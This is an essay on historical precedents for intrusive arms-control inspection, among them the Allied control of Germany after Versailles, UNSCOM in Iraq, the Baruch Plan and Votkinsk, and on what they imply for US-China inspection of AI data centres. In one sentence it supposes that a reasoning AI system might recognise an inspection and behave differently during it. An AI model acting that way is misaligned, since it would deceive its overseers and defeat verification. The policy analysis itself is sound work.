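# Precedents for intrusive monitoring of great powers, and whether AI needs political structures without precedent

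## What would count as intrusive monitoring of a great power

States that agree to limit a weapon usually want to check on each other. Mostly they do this from outside, with satellites and intelligence services, or they accept each other's declarations. Occasionally they let foreign inspectors in. Inspection is being discussed again because many proposals to limit advanced AI would put American inspectors inside Chinese AI data centres (the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models) and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. Whether this has a precedent depends on the historical record and on how similar a past case must be to count.

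*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the most literal form of intrusive monitoring, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". Each country's inspectors would have physical access to the other's leading AI companies, where they would work alongside staff, question them, and read (but not alter) internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The commentary treats the question of precedent as settled because Russian and American inspectors spent more than two decades entering each other's military bases and counting warheads by hand. It concludes that checking work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen should be possible too.

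NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the past. It expects American firms to follow any agreed limits because of the rule of law, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that nobody in China does. It thinks the same happened with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet arms control.

### Why an AI agreement would need inspectors

No higher authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, and neither can compel the other without consequences it would be unwilling to accept. An agreement between them lasts only while each prefers it to unrestrained competition. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Both states do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each is tempted to race ahead while the other holds back.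 Restraint can survive if the two expect to keep dealing with each other and each can detect cheating in time to respond. If nobody can detect cheating, the agreement will probably not change what either state does.

Satellites show how large a data centre is, and other sources may suggest what hardware it holds. But the same chips can run a permitted computation or a forbidden one, and the building looks the same from outside either way. Proposed agreements therefore tend to include inspections inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI computing, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a practical reason for this. Many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible in 2024, and physical access can often stand in for them.

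Inspection can't create a shared interest where there is none. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. Daley finds this plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a large enough lead would be decisive and permanent, the leader has little reason to warn its rival, however good the inspectors are. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. They think verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, though they too say that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

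### Basic terms

Here, a great power is a state strong enough that others cannot force it to comply without unacceptable losses. Today that mainly means the United States and China. Because the definition depends on relative strength, a country can be a great power in one decade and not in the next.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. An episode Daley recounts shows why it helps to separate the two, though many writers do not (Harack and colleagues use "verification" for both). In early 1963 American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington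 wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation, and better instruments alone would not have settled the disagreement. The talks on a complete ban failed over this and other differences, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow on-site inspections, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes it as not on track to enter into force.

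Monitoring is intrusive when it requires access to a state's territory, facilities or records. Access to records matters for AI because an inspector who reads a laboratory's logs from abroad may learn more than one who enters the country to count missiles.

### A scale of intrusiveness

The main forms of monitoring run roughly as follows, from least to most intrusive.

1. Remote observation. A state uses its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that treaties from SALT I, the American-Soviet missile agreement of 1972, to New START in 2010 explicitly authorised this and forbade the parties to interfere with it.

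2. Exchange of data. The monitored state hands over information itself, and the other side has to decide how far to believe it. A modest AI example is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported. ("Super intelligence" here is the White House's new name for AI in general. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.) In mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational.

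3. Scheduled inspection. Inspectors visit declared sites on agreed terms. Inspectors made hundreds of such on-site visits in the first few years of START I, a treaty on American and former Soviet long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 1994, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that borrows from it.

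4. Permanent presence. Inspectors live at the site. For thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The name for this is portal monitoring.

5. Challenge inspection. The accuser picks the site and demands entry at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, authorises such inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no state party's request has ever led to one.

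6. Foreign or international ownership. The state gives up sole control of the facility, so that outsiders help to run what they would otherwise inspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists a version for AI: neutral data centres that rival parties would build jointly and guard together.

The order is approximate, because a permanent post at a factory gate can reveal less than one scheduled visit in which inspectors open the computers and question the engineers. At Votkinsk, the Americans checked what came out of the factory. Whole-lab inspection under the AI Frontiers proposal would reveal much more, because inspectors would be in the room where people do the work.

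Equipment makes the order even less clear. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection of a data centre as invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively invasive, but only during set-up. States can also make inspections less intrusive through managed access, a set of rules that lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. They want these rules because access that proves compliance can also reveal things a rival could exploit, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off.

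It also matters who supplies the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. A bilateral agreement between the US and China that followed this pattern would send each country's nationals into the other's laboratories, an awkward arrangement for rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists American and allied fears of Chinese espionage among the reasons to expect an international AI inspectorate made up of US allies, without China. Such a body might do useful work, but it would not monitor China.

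Agreements with real inspection are also a minority. *Who watches the watchers*, by Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi, coded 128 arms-control agreements by the access they gave inspectors, the burden they placed on the inspected, and the means they offered to contest a finding. It found that states have far more often agreed to consultations and declarations than to inspections.

### Two meanings of "no precedent"

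The Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring at Votkinsk, and the United States accepted it in Utah. People who call an AI inspection regime unprecedented are therefore wrong if they mean that no great power has ever accepted intrusive monitoring. They have a stronger case if they mean that no great power has accepted it for something it thought vital and could not replace.

On what Harack and colleagues call a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitutes. They also offer a milder reading, in which new technologies sometimes led governments to seriously examine arrangements that would have been unthinkable in other eras. But governments can examine an arrangement without adopting it, so much of the pessimistic reading could still be true. The monitoring at Votkinsk doesn't settle the matter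 either, because the treaty that established it, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, eliminated one class of missile and both sides kept their intercontinental ones.

The other meaning is that nobody has ever governed a technology that can reason. No historical case can refute this directly, so the useful question is what difference reasoning makes. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) lists several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons and other past objects of treaties: private companies build it, it has both civilian and military uses ("dual use"), not everyone yet sees it as dangerous, and the money at stake is enormous. These are real obstacles, but none of them has to do with reasoning. Private companies also run chemical plants, and many chemicals are dual use.

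*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that past verification rested on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw a similar contrast with chemical weapons inspectors, who can check whether a banned substance is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Unlike a chemical agent, an AI system that can reason might also recognise an inspection and behave differently during it.

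Someone could accept Votkinsk as a full precedent for letting rivals in and still doubt that inspectors would know what to look for in an AI laboratory. This doubt matters less for a limit on the amount of computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, than for a limit on what AI systems may be able to do. Scher claims only that the parts of an AI treaty "have been done before to some extent", not that anyone has combined them or that doing so would be routine.

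### Five questions for each case

Historical cases differ so much that a simple count of inspections would mislead. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Was the state a great power at the time? Most inspection falls on states that were not. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' figures. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *Who watches the watchers* stresses, put the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and left the arsenals of the powerful outside the same scrutiny.

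2. Did it consent? A signature is weak evidence if the alternative was occupation or ruin. *Who watches the watchers* adds a useful check, which is whether the state could refuse or walk away without losing everything.

3. Did the monitoring reach what the state competed over? States find it easier to open up things they can do without. Harack and colleagues observe that governments negotiated over chemical and biological weapons in the shadow of nuclear ones, and that at least some key participants thought those talks relatively unimportant. Advanced AI is close to the centre of the present rivalry, so cases that touched only the margins of an earlier one count for less.

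4. Could anyone punish a violation? Detection deters only if something follows from it. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself or an ally, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a great-power patron. Against a great power itself, the likeliest penalty is that the other side stops complying too. That may be enough, if the other side can catch up before the cheater's advantage becomes permanent.

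5. How long did it last? The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed thirteen years. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, on Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate, so an AI inspectorate that lasted as long would have to rewrite its procedures many times over. Duration also needs some care as evidence, since an inspection regime can end because a party walked out or because the inspectors had finished the job.

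## Inspection imposed after defeat: Germany from 1920 and Iraq from 1991

In the 1920s French, British, Belgian, Italian and Japanese officers had the right to enter any barracks, fort or arms factory in Germany. This is a weaker precedent for inspecting a great power than it looks. Germany had been a great power in 1914 and was one again by the late 1930s, but it admitted the officers because it had just lost a war and could not keep them out.

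The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited its army to 100,000 men, dissolved its General Staff, and banned it from having tanks, poison gas, submarines or military aircraft. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and the air force, were to make sure that Germany complied. Article 205 entitled their members to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. Germany had to give them the documents they asked for, supply the labour for breaking up weapons, and pay all the commissions' costs. The notes in the U.S. State Department's annotated text of the treaty, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, put the upkeep of the three commissions at about 28.8 million gold marks in total. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) gives a higher figure of over 38 million by 1924.

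The Allies would not accept anything similar for themselves. French delegates at the same peace conference proposed that the new League of Nations verify the armaments of all its members (Burns and Urquidi, 1968, *Disarmament in Perspective*). President Woodrow Wilson answered that members would have to rely on each other's good faith. In February 1919 the commission drafting the League's founding document rejected the French amendment by 12 votes to 3.

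### What the Control Commission did

General Charles Nollet, the French president of the military commission (usually called "the Control Commission"), had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. The air commission began with 258 officers, and the naval commission still had 236 in August 1921. General J. H. Morgan, a British member, thought these numbers far too small. Time's *Momentous Transition* describes some 200 officers living well at Germany's expense, each with a car and a German chauffeur. Tanner counts 33,381 inspections, or about 850 for each month in which the Commission was inspecting.

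Eight officers stayed permanently in Essen, the home of the arms maker Krupp, to watch the main arms factories. Germany objected that the inspectors' right to visit as often as they liked did not include a right to stay. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who headed the Allied committee above the Commission, overruled the objection. The Allies therefore had a permanent presence at arms factories more than sixty years before Votkinsk, though the arrangement was not reciprocal.

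In July 1922 a British minister told Parliament that Germany had surrendered 33,410 guns and gun barrels, 87,351 machine-guns, 4.37 million rifles and carbines, and 14,260 aeroplanes, and that German workers or the Allies had destroyed them (Hansard 1922). The Commission believed that extremists might still be hiding a negligible number of guns and rifles. The minister added that the Commission had achieved far more than its own members had thought possible.

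It's less clear how the Commission could know how many weapons remained. Its inspectors could count the weapons handed in, but they never had a reliable starting total to subtract them from. The treaty took effect almost seven months after Germany signed it, and in the meantime the German army demobilised without inspectors present. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. The German government claimed to have already destroyed others, and the Allies could not check this claim.

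The inspectors also had to decide what counted as a weapon. The treaty did not define "war material", and Morgan wondered whether it included a field kitchen or a lorry. Nitrogen compounds could become fertiliser or gunpowder. General Francis Bingham, who ran the armaments branch, found that sporting and military rifles were made with practically the same machinery. His officers ruled case by case. Dual use made the inspectors' work slower and more arbitrary, but they still closed or converted a large number of factories.

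### Obstruction

Open violence was rare, though crowds stoned Allied cars at Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1922, and Germany paid a fine. The daily obstruction involved the German liaison officers, whom inspectors needed to get into a site. A liaison officer might fail to appear, warn that the workers would attack, or say that only someone more senior could answer the question. In January 1921 the naval commission reported that such tactics had almost stopped the destruction of war material.

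German companies also resisted disarmament. Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns at a single plant in Saxony. Four factories had built or were building 57 civilian aircraft without permission. One firm was making conning towers for submarines, allegedly for a Dutch customer, and the Germans refused to show the drawings. Krupp did not start demolishing its great gun-making plants until October 1925.

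The inspectors responded by paying informers. A tip that led to hidden weapons earned up to 2.5% of their value, to a maximum of 10,000 marks, using funds the German government had to provide. According to Tanner, the Commission claimed 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of some 60 million people. Still, the use of informers shows that the inspectors' legal right to go anywhere was of limited use when they did not know where the weapons were.

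The Allies could also disagree about what the same facts meant. In the terms used earlier, their monitoring was fairly good, but they disputed the verification. In June 1920 the heads of the Commission's three branches reported on whether Germany was acting in good faith. The only definite violation Bingham could name was the manufacture of some 77 mm guns at Essen, and he blamed the delays on disorder in the country. The head of the fortifications branch saw a calculated policy of delay, while the head of the third branch thought Germany had made an effort. Britain and Italy tended to believe that the German government was unable to comply faster, and France and Belgium that it was unwilling.

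### Why the Allies left

In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over disarmament and unpaid reparations. Germany complied, and had met most of the military terms by the autumn. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, over reparations alone, Germany refused to deal with any inspection team that included French or Belgian officers. Inspectors made three visits that year, and inspection did not properly resume until September 1924, so the Allies lost nearly two years of access.

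When the inspectors returned, they carried out more than 2,000 visits in five months. By Tanner's account, they found that Germany had complied with the disarmament terms in 95% of cases. The remaining 5% included significant violations. Germany had rebuilt the General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits beyond the permitted 100,000 men, and had left many arms factories unconverted. A Reuters summary of the Commission's report, in the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), adds charges that Germany hid weapons and concealed the military training of young people. The Allies kept their troops in the northern Rhineland past the January 1925 deadline for leaving.

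The Allies had been tiring of the work for some time. A letter in the War Office's *Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control in Germany* (1920) shows that Italy was already raising the question of a smaller staff that year. The United States never sent inspectors, because the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. France took over the American places and with them four of the nine votes on the Commission's council. This annoyed Britain enough that the Allies replaced majority voting with unanimity in 1923, after which inspection slowed considerably.

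The Locarno Pact of December 1925 settled Germany's western borders by agreement, and Germany joined the League the following September. In early December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported, citing German Social Democrats, that the German army had been making warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. A few days later the Allies announced that they would withdraw the Control Commission anyway. It closed on 31 January 1927, and a dispute over fortifications in eastern Germany continued almost until then. Morgan later said the Allies had withdrawn the Commission in exchange for Locarno. The League inherited a right to investigate Germany by majority vote but never used it.

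### What Germany had hidden

The most serious violations were in Russia. German officers and companies had arranged with the Soviet government to work on tanks at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov, and to train pilots at Lipetsk. The German navy subsidised a submarine design office in The Hague. Inside Germany, the army had hidden weapons from the start and gave arms, money and training to an illegal paramilitary force, the "black Reichswehr" (German History in Documents and Images, *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses*, 1919).

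The inspectors in Germany missed surprisingly little of importance, according to Burns and Urquidi, who relied on later research in captured German archives. They caution that people who violate treaties may not leave documents for historians to find. Their verdict also seems generous given Germany's programme in the Soviet Union, which the Allies learned of in detail only when German politicians leaked it. Better inspectors would not have helped much, because their rights ended at the German border and the tanks and aircraft were outside it. An AI agreement that covered only data centres on American and Chinese soil would have the same gap.

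It is also unclear how much the cheating mattered. Burns and Urquidi judge that it did not significantly strengthen Germany before Hitler took power in 1933. Tanner agrees about the illegally trained troops, who would not have matched France's active army even when mobilised. But Tanner is more worried about the research and testing, which kept German designers up to date. Although the Allies could melt down guns, they had no comparable way to remove the designers' knowledge.

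The British and French governments thought at the time that the inspections had worked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites Foreign Office papers in which British officials worried, as the inspectors were leaving, about whether they could still tell if Germany was complying.

### Does Germany count?

Germany is strong evidence that inspectors can cope with a large industrial economy. The inspectors stayed for seven years and inspected the army, the arms industry and the dual-use factories behind it, which were what the Allies feared.

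The German case counts for much less as an example of a great power accepting inspection. Germany was not a great power in the early 1920s, when France and Belgium could march into the Ruhr without meeting an army. It had no seat at the peace conference and could not realistically refuse the terms. By the time it reintroduced conscription in 1935, it was much harder to coerce, and the inspectors had been gone for eight years.

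The Allies left Germany in January 1927 because Britain wanted a settlement more than it wanted full compliance, and France could not go on alone. Germany had not yet grown too strong for them, as it still had a small army with no heavy weapons.

### Iraq: wider powers over a weaker state

Iraq was never a great power, but the inspections there from 1991 show how far a coalition can go when it is willing to use force. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out. Security Council resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's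 help.

Johan Molander, who worked for UNSCOM, lists its rights in his chapter on Iraq in Tanner's volume. Inspectors could enter any site without restriction, keep documents, interview people, take samples out of the country, install equipment and photograph Iraq from the air. They used UN helicopters and an American high-altitude surveillance plane with UN markings, which Iraq regularly denounced as a spy plane. Resolution 687 was in some ways milder than Versailles, though, because it put no permanent limit on Iraq's conventional forces.

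The first inspection took place on 14 May 1991. By the end of the year, UNSCOM and the Agency had completed 23 missions to about 120 sites. They uncovered three separate programmes for enriching uranium and an advanced design for a nuclear weapon, although Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one. They also oversaw the destruction of 62 ballistic missiles and began to account for what Molander calls a gigantic chemical weapons programme.

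Iraq gave up little of this willingly. In June 1991 it loaded calutrons, large machines for separating uranium, onto lorries and drove them around the country. Iraqi guards held inspectors outside one barracks until the lorries had gone. Headquarters in New York then directed the team to another site at Fallujah, where guards fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the convoy. Iraq admitted to the programme after the Security Council issued a stern warning and sent a high-level mission. In early 1992 it refused to destroy equipment for making missiles. It agreed on 19 March, as American warships moved in the Gulf, and at the same time declared several missiles it had been hiding.

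Even these inspectors missed a great deal. In 1992 Iraq was concealing most of its biological weapons programme, and it continued to do so for years. Yet Molander wrote that year that outsiders had tended to exaggerate Iraq's biological weapons capabilities and that destroying them had posed no problem. Coe and Vaynman note that the concealment came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

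### The inspectors as spies

UNSCOM could not have worked without foreign intelligence. It sent Iraq's declarations to some sixty governments for comment and used their satellite images to plan its visits. A human source explained evidence that led to the discovery of the calutrons. UNSCOM had no regular budget for its headquarters staff, so governments lent most of them, and its nuclear weapons experts came from the weapons laboratories of nuclear-armed states. This dependence on governments made the inspections effective, but it must also have made it easy for an intelligence service to place its own people on the teams.

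The CIA did penetrate the inspections in Iraq. The United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him at the time, and Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. They think Iraq resisted inspectors for so long more because of this danger than because of any hidden weapons. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, which they believe obstructs arms control generally.

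Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

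In December 1998 the inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British aircraft bombed it, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years. They returned in November 2002, under a new Security Council resolution and the threat of invasion, and left again in March 2003, just before the invasion. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the occupied country and found no stocks of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam meant to resume them once sanctions ended. In 2002 American intelligence agencies had believed otherwise, mostly on presumption. Iraq had previously hidden things well, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them.

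Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse complete access, and the war would not have happened. Their claim about Iraq's motives is persuasive for the later years, when there was little left to hide, but less so for 1991, when Iraq was driving calutrons around to keep them from the inspectors. Their claim about the war is weaker, because it assumes that a United States already trying to remove Saddam would have settled for proof that he was disarmed. Since he hoped to rearm, that proof would have stayed valid only under permanent inspection.

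UNSCOM answered to the Security Council rather than to Washington, and its chairman was a Swedish diplomat. Molander took this as a sign of impartiality. But a member of the coalition still used the inspections for its own purposes, so making an AI inspectorate international would not by itself reassure a state that fears spies.

### How far coercion goes

Germany and Iraq both opened sites that no state would willingly show a rival, and both did so under threat. The threats had to be repeated, and they depended on continued agreement among the states making them. The Allies fell out over Germany within a few years. By the late 1990s the permanent members of the Security Council were openly divided over the sanctions and inspections imposed on Iraq. Molander had thought in 1992 that Saddam's brutality would hold the coalition together, because no government could easily argue for leniency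 while he remained in power.

Nobody can send the United States or China an ultimatum like the one Germany received in 1921. Either would have to get something in return for admitting inspectors, most obviously the right to inspect the other side. Germany had wanted reciprocity too. In 1919 its delegates offered to disarm if the other members of the League also reduced their arms within two years and there was no foreign supervision. The Allies refused these conditions but promised to open negotiations on general disarmament. Those negotiations never led to general disarmament, and Burns and Urquidi think this failure made people in Britain and America much readier to accept Germany's repudiation of the military terms.

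## International ownership of nuclear material: the Baruch Plan and Euratom

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which every country, including the United States, would hand its uranium mines and its plants for making bomb material to an international authority. The United States would also eventually give up its bombs. The Allies had refused Germany this kind of reciprocity in 1919. The Soviet Union did not accept the plan. In 1957 six West European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which legally owns its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium. Euratom has inspected civil plants in two nuclear-armed states.

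### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to the commission, and the committee recruited five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power and dam-building agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They took under eight weeks to write *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

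The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work. Making fuel for a power station involves many of the same steps as making explosive for a bomb. If governments ran the plants and promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for.

This would take a lot of inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium. The Allies had sent only slightly more officers to disarm the whole German army. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would be foreigners with special privileges asking questions in mines and factories, and Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

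Good engineers would not want to be inspectors either. The consultants thought that hunting for bad faith gave inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". But inspection would need good engineers, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. And however many inspectors there were, a state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

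The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors who found one would not need to know what the uranium was for. The consultants wanted other countries to treat such a mine as an unambiguous "danger signal" while they still had enough time to respond.

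Governments and companies could still do anything that was not dangerous. The report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine counted as safe. Large power reactors could be safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat so that it was useless in a bomb without major reprocessing. About half of atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants, and the rest could come from national or private ones.

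Some of this was wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which draws lessons from the episode for later technologies, point out that the kind of denaturing the plan relied on isn't technically possible. The consultants who wrote the report had partly allowed for such errors, by warning that the line between safe and dangerous would move and giving the Authority the job of redrawing it. They were more confident about uranium. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if bombs could be made from clay or iron, but that no evidence suggested they could. This has held up well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium and plutonium are still unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

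International ownership would still require inspection. The Authority's geologists would have a right to survey any region, and its engineers would inspect licensed reactors while visiting to give advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority in. This was an early version of the challenge inspection, except that a court, rather than the accuser, would request access.

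The consultants did not think the United Nations could stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. They therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized those on its territory, its rivals could do the same. This safeguard required building plants that could make bomb material in countries that had none. The consultants accepted that because they expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway.

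Until the plan was fully working, the United States would keep most of its advantages. It would release its knowledge in stages and continue making bombs until a date the report left governments to negotiate. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might let a capable rival build a bomb in four years instead of five.

### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and secured the power to make policy. He addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the report's proposals for the Authority, the danger signals and the worldwide distribution of plants.

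The Baruch Plan's main addition was penalties for violations. Baruch wanted them to be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or wilfully interfering with its work. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment for violating the atomic agreement. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

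The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch also proposed that it stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, which would have given the United States secret information before it gave up much. They describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped after the survey and lost little. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and promised that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. Baruch's version was harsher in tone and in its penalties, but Moscow had reason to dislike the order of the steps in both plans.

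Baruch did weaken the ownership requirements, though this probably mattered less to Moscow. The consultants wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, but Baruch proposed "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities and let the arrangements for mines vary with circumstances. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have wanted to preserve a role for private industry.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

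Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons outright. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, says countries would have to destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations severely. Only the United States had any bombs, so in practice it would disarm first. Gromyko wanted to discuss enforcement only after the treaty was in force, according to the Department of Energy's history on OSTI, its scientific information service. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

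The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that countries had broken, including one on poisoning wells (*Soviet's Proposal*). In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace. He also said the Soviet proposal did not rely only on national courts, because the Security Council could impose sanctions (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*), but the Soviet Union could have vetoed them.

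The Soviet position moved a little in the autumn. The historian David Holloway traces the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. By the end of December Gromyko was even willing to let inspectors make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

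On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a *New York Herald Tribune* report, Kihss (1946) described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. That was too optimistic, because Gromyko was still asking the Commission to go through the American proposals item by item and to draft a ban on atomic weapons without delay.

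Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had voted for an international agency that would manage the most dangerous plants. None of them would have considered going this far in 1919, but the vote is weak evidence that they would have let the agency in, because it was only on a recommendation. The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and a treaty would then have needed ratification, which in the United States required the Senate's consent.

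The Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission issued a second report and then, in May 1948, a third in which it admitted a stalemate, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

### Why the plan failed

Contemporary critics put much of the blame on Baruch's attack on the veto. Time reported that delegates were privately calling the idea "unrealistic" soon after his speech. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, also thought it was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. The report that the Commission adopted more or less conceded this by noting that a grave violation might give other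 countries a right to self-defence. Baruch had made the veto so prominent that he could hardly compromise on it, even though it probably made little practical difference.

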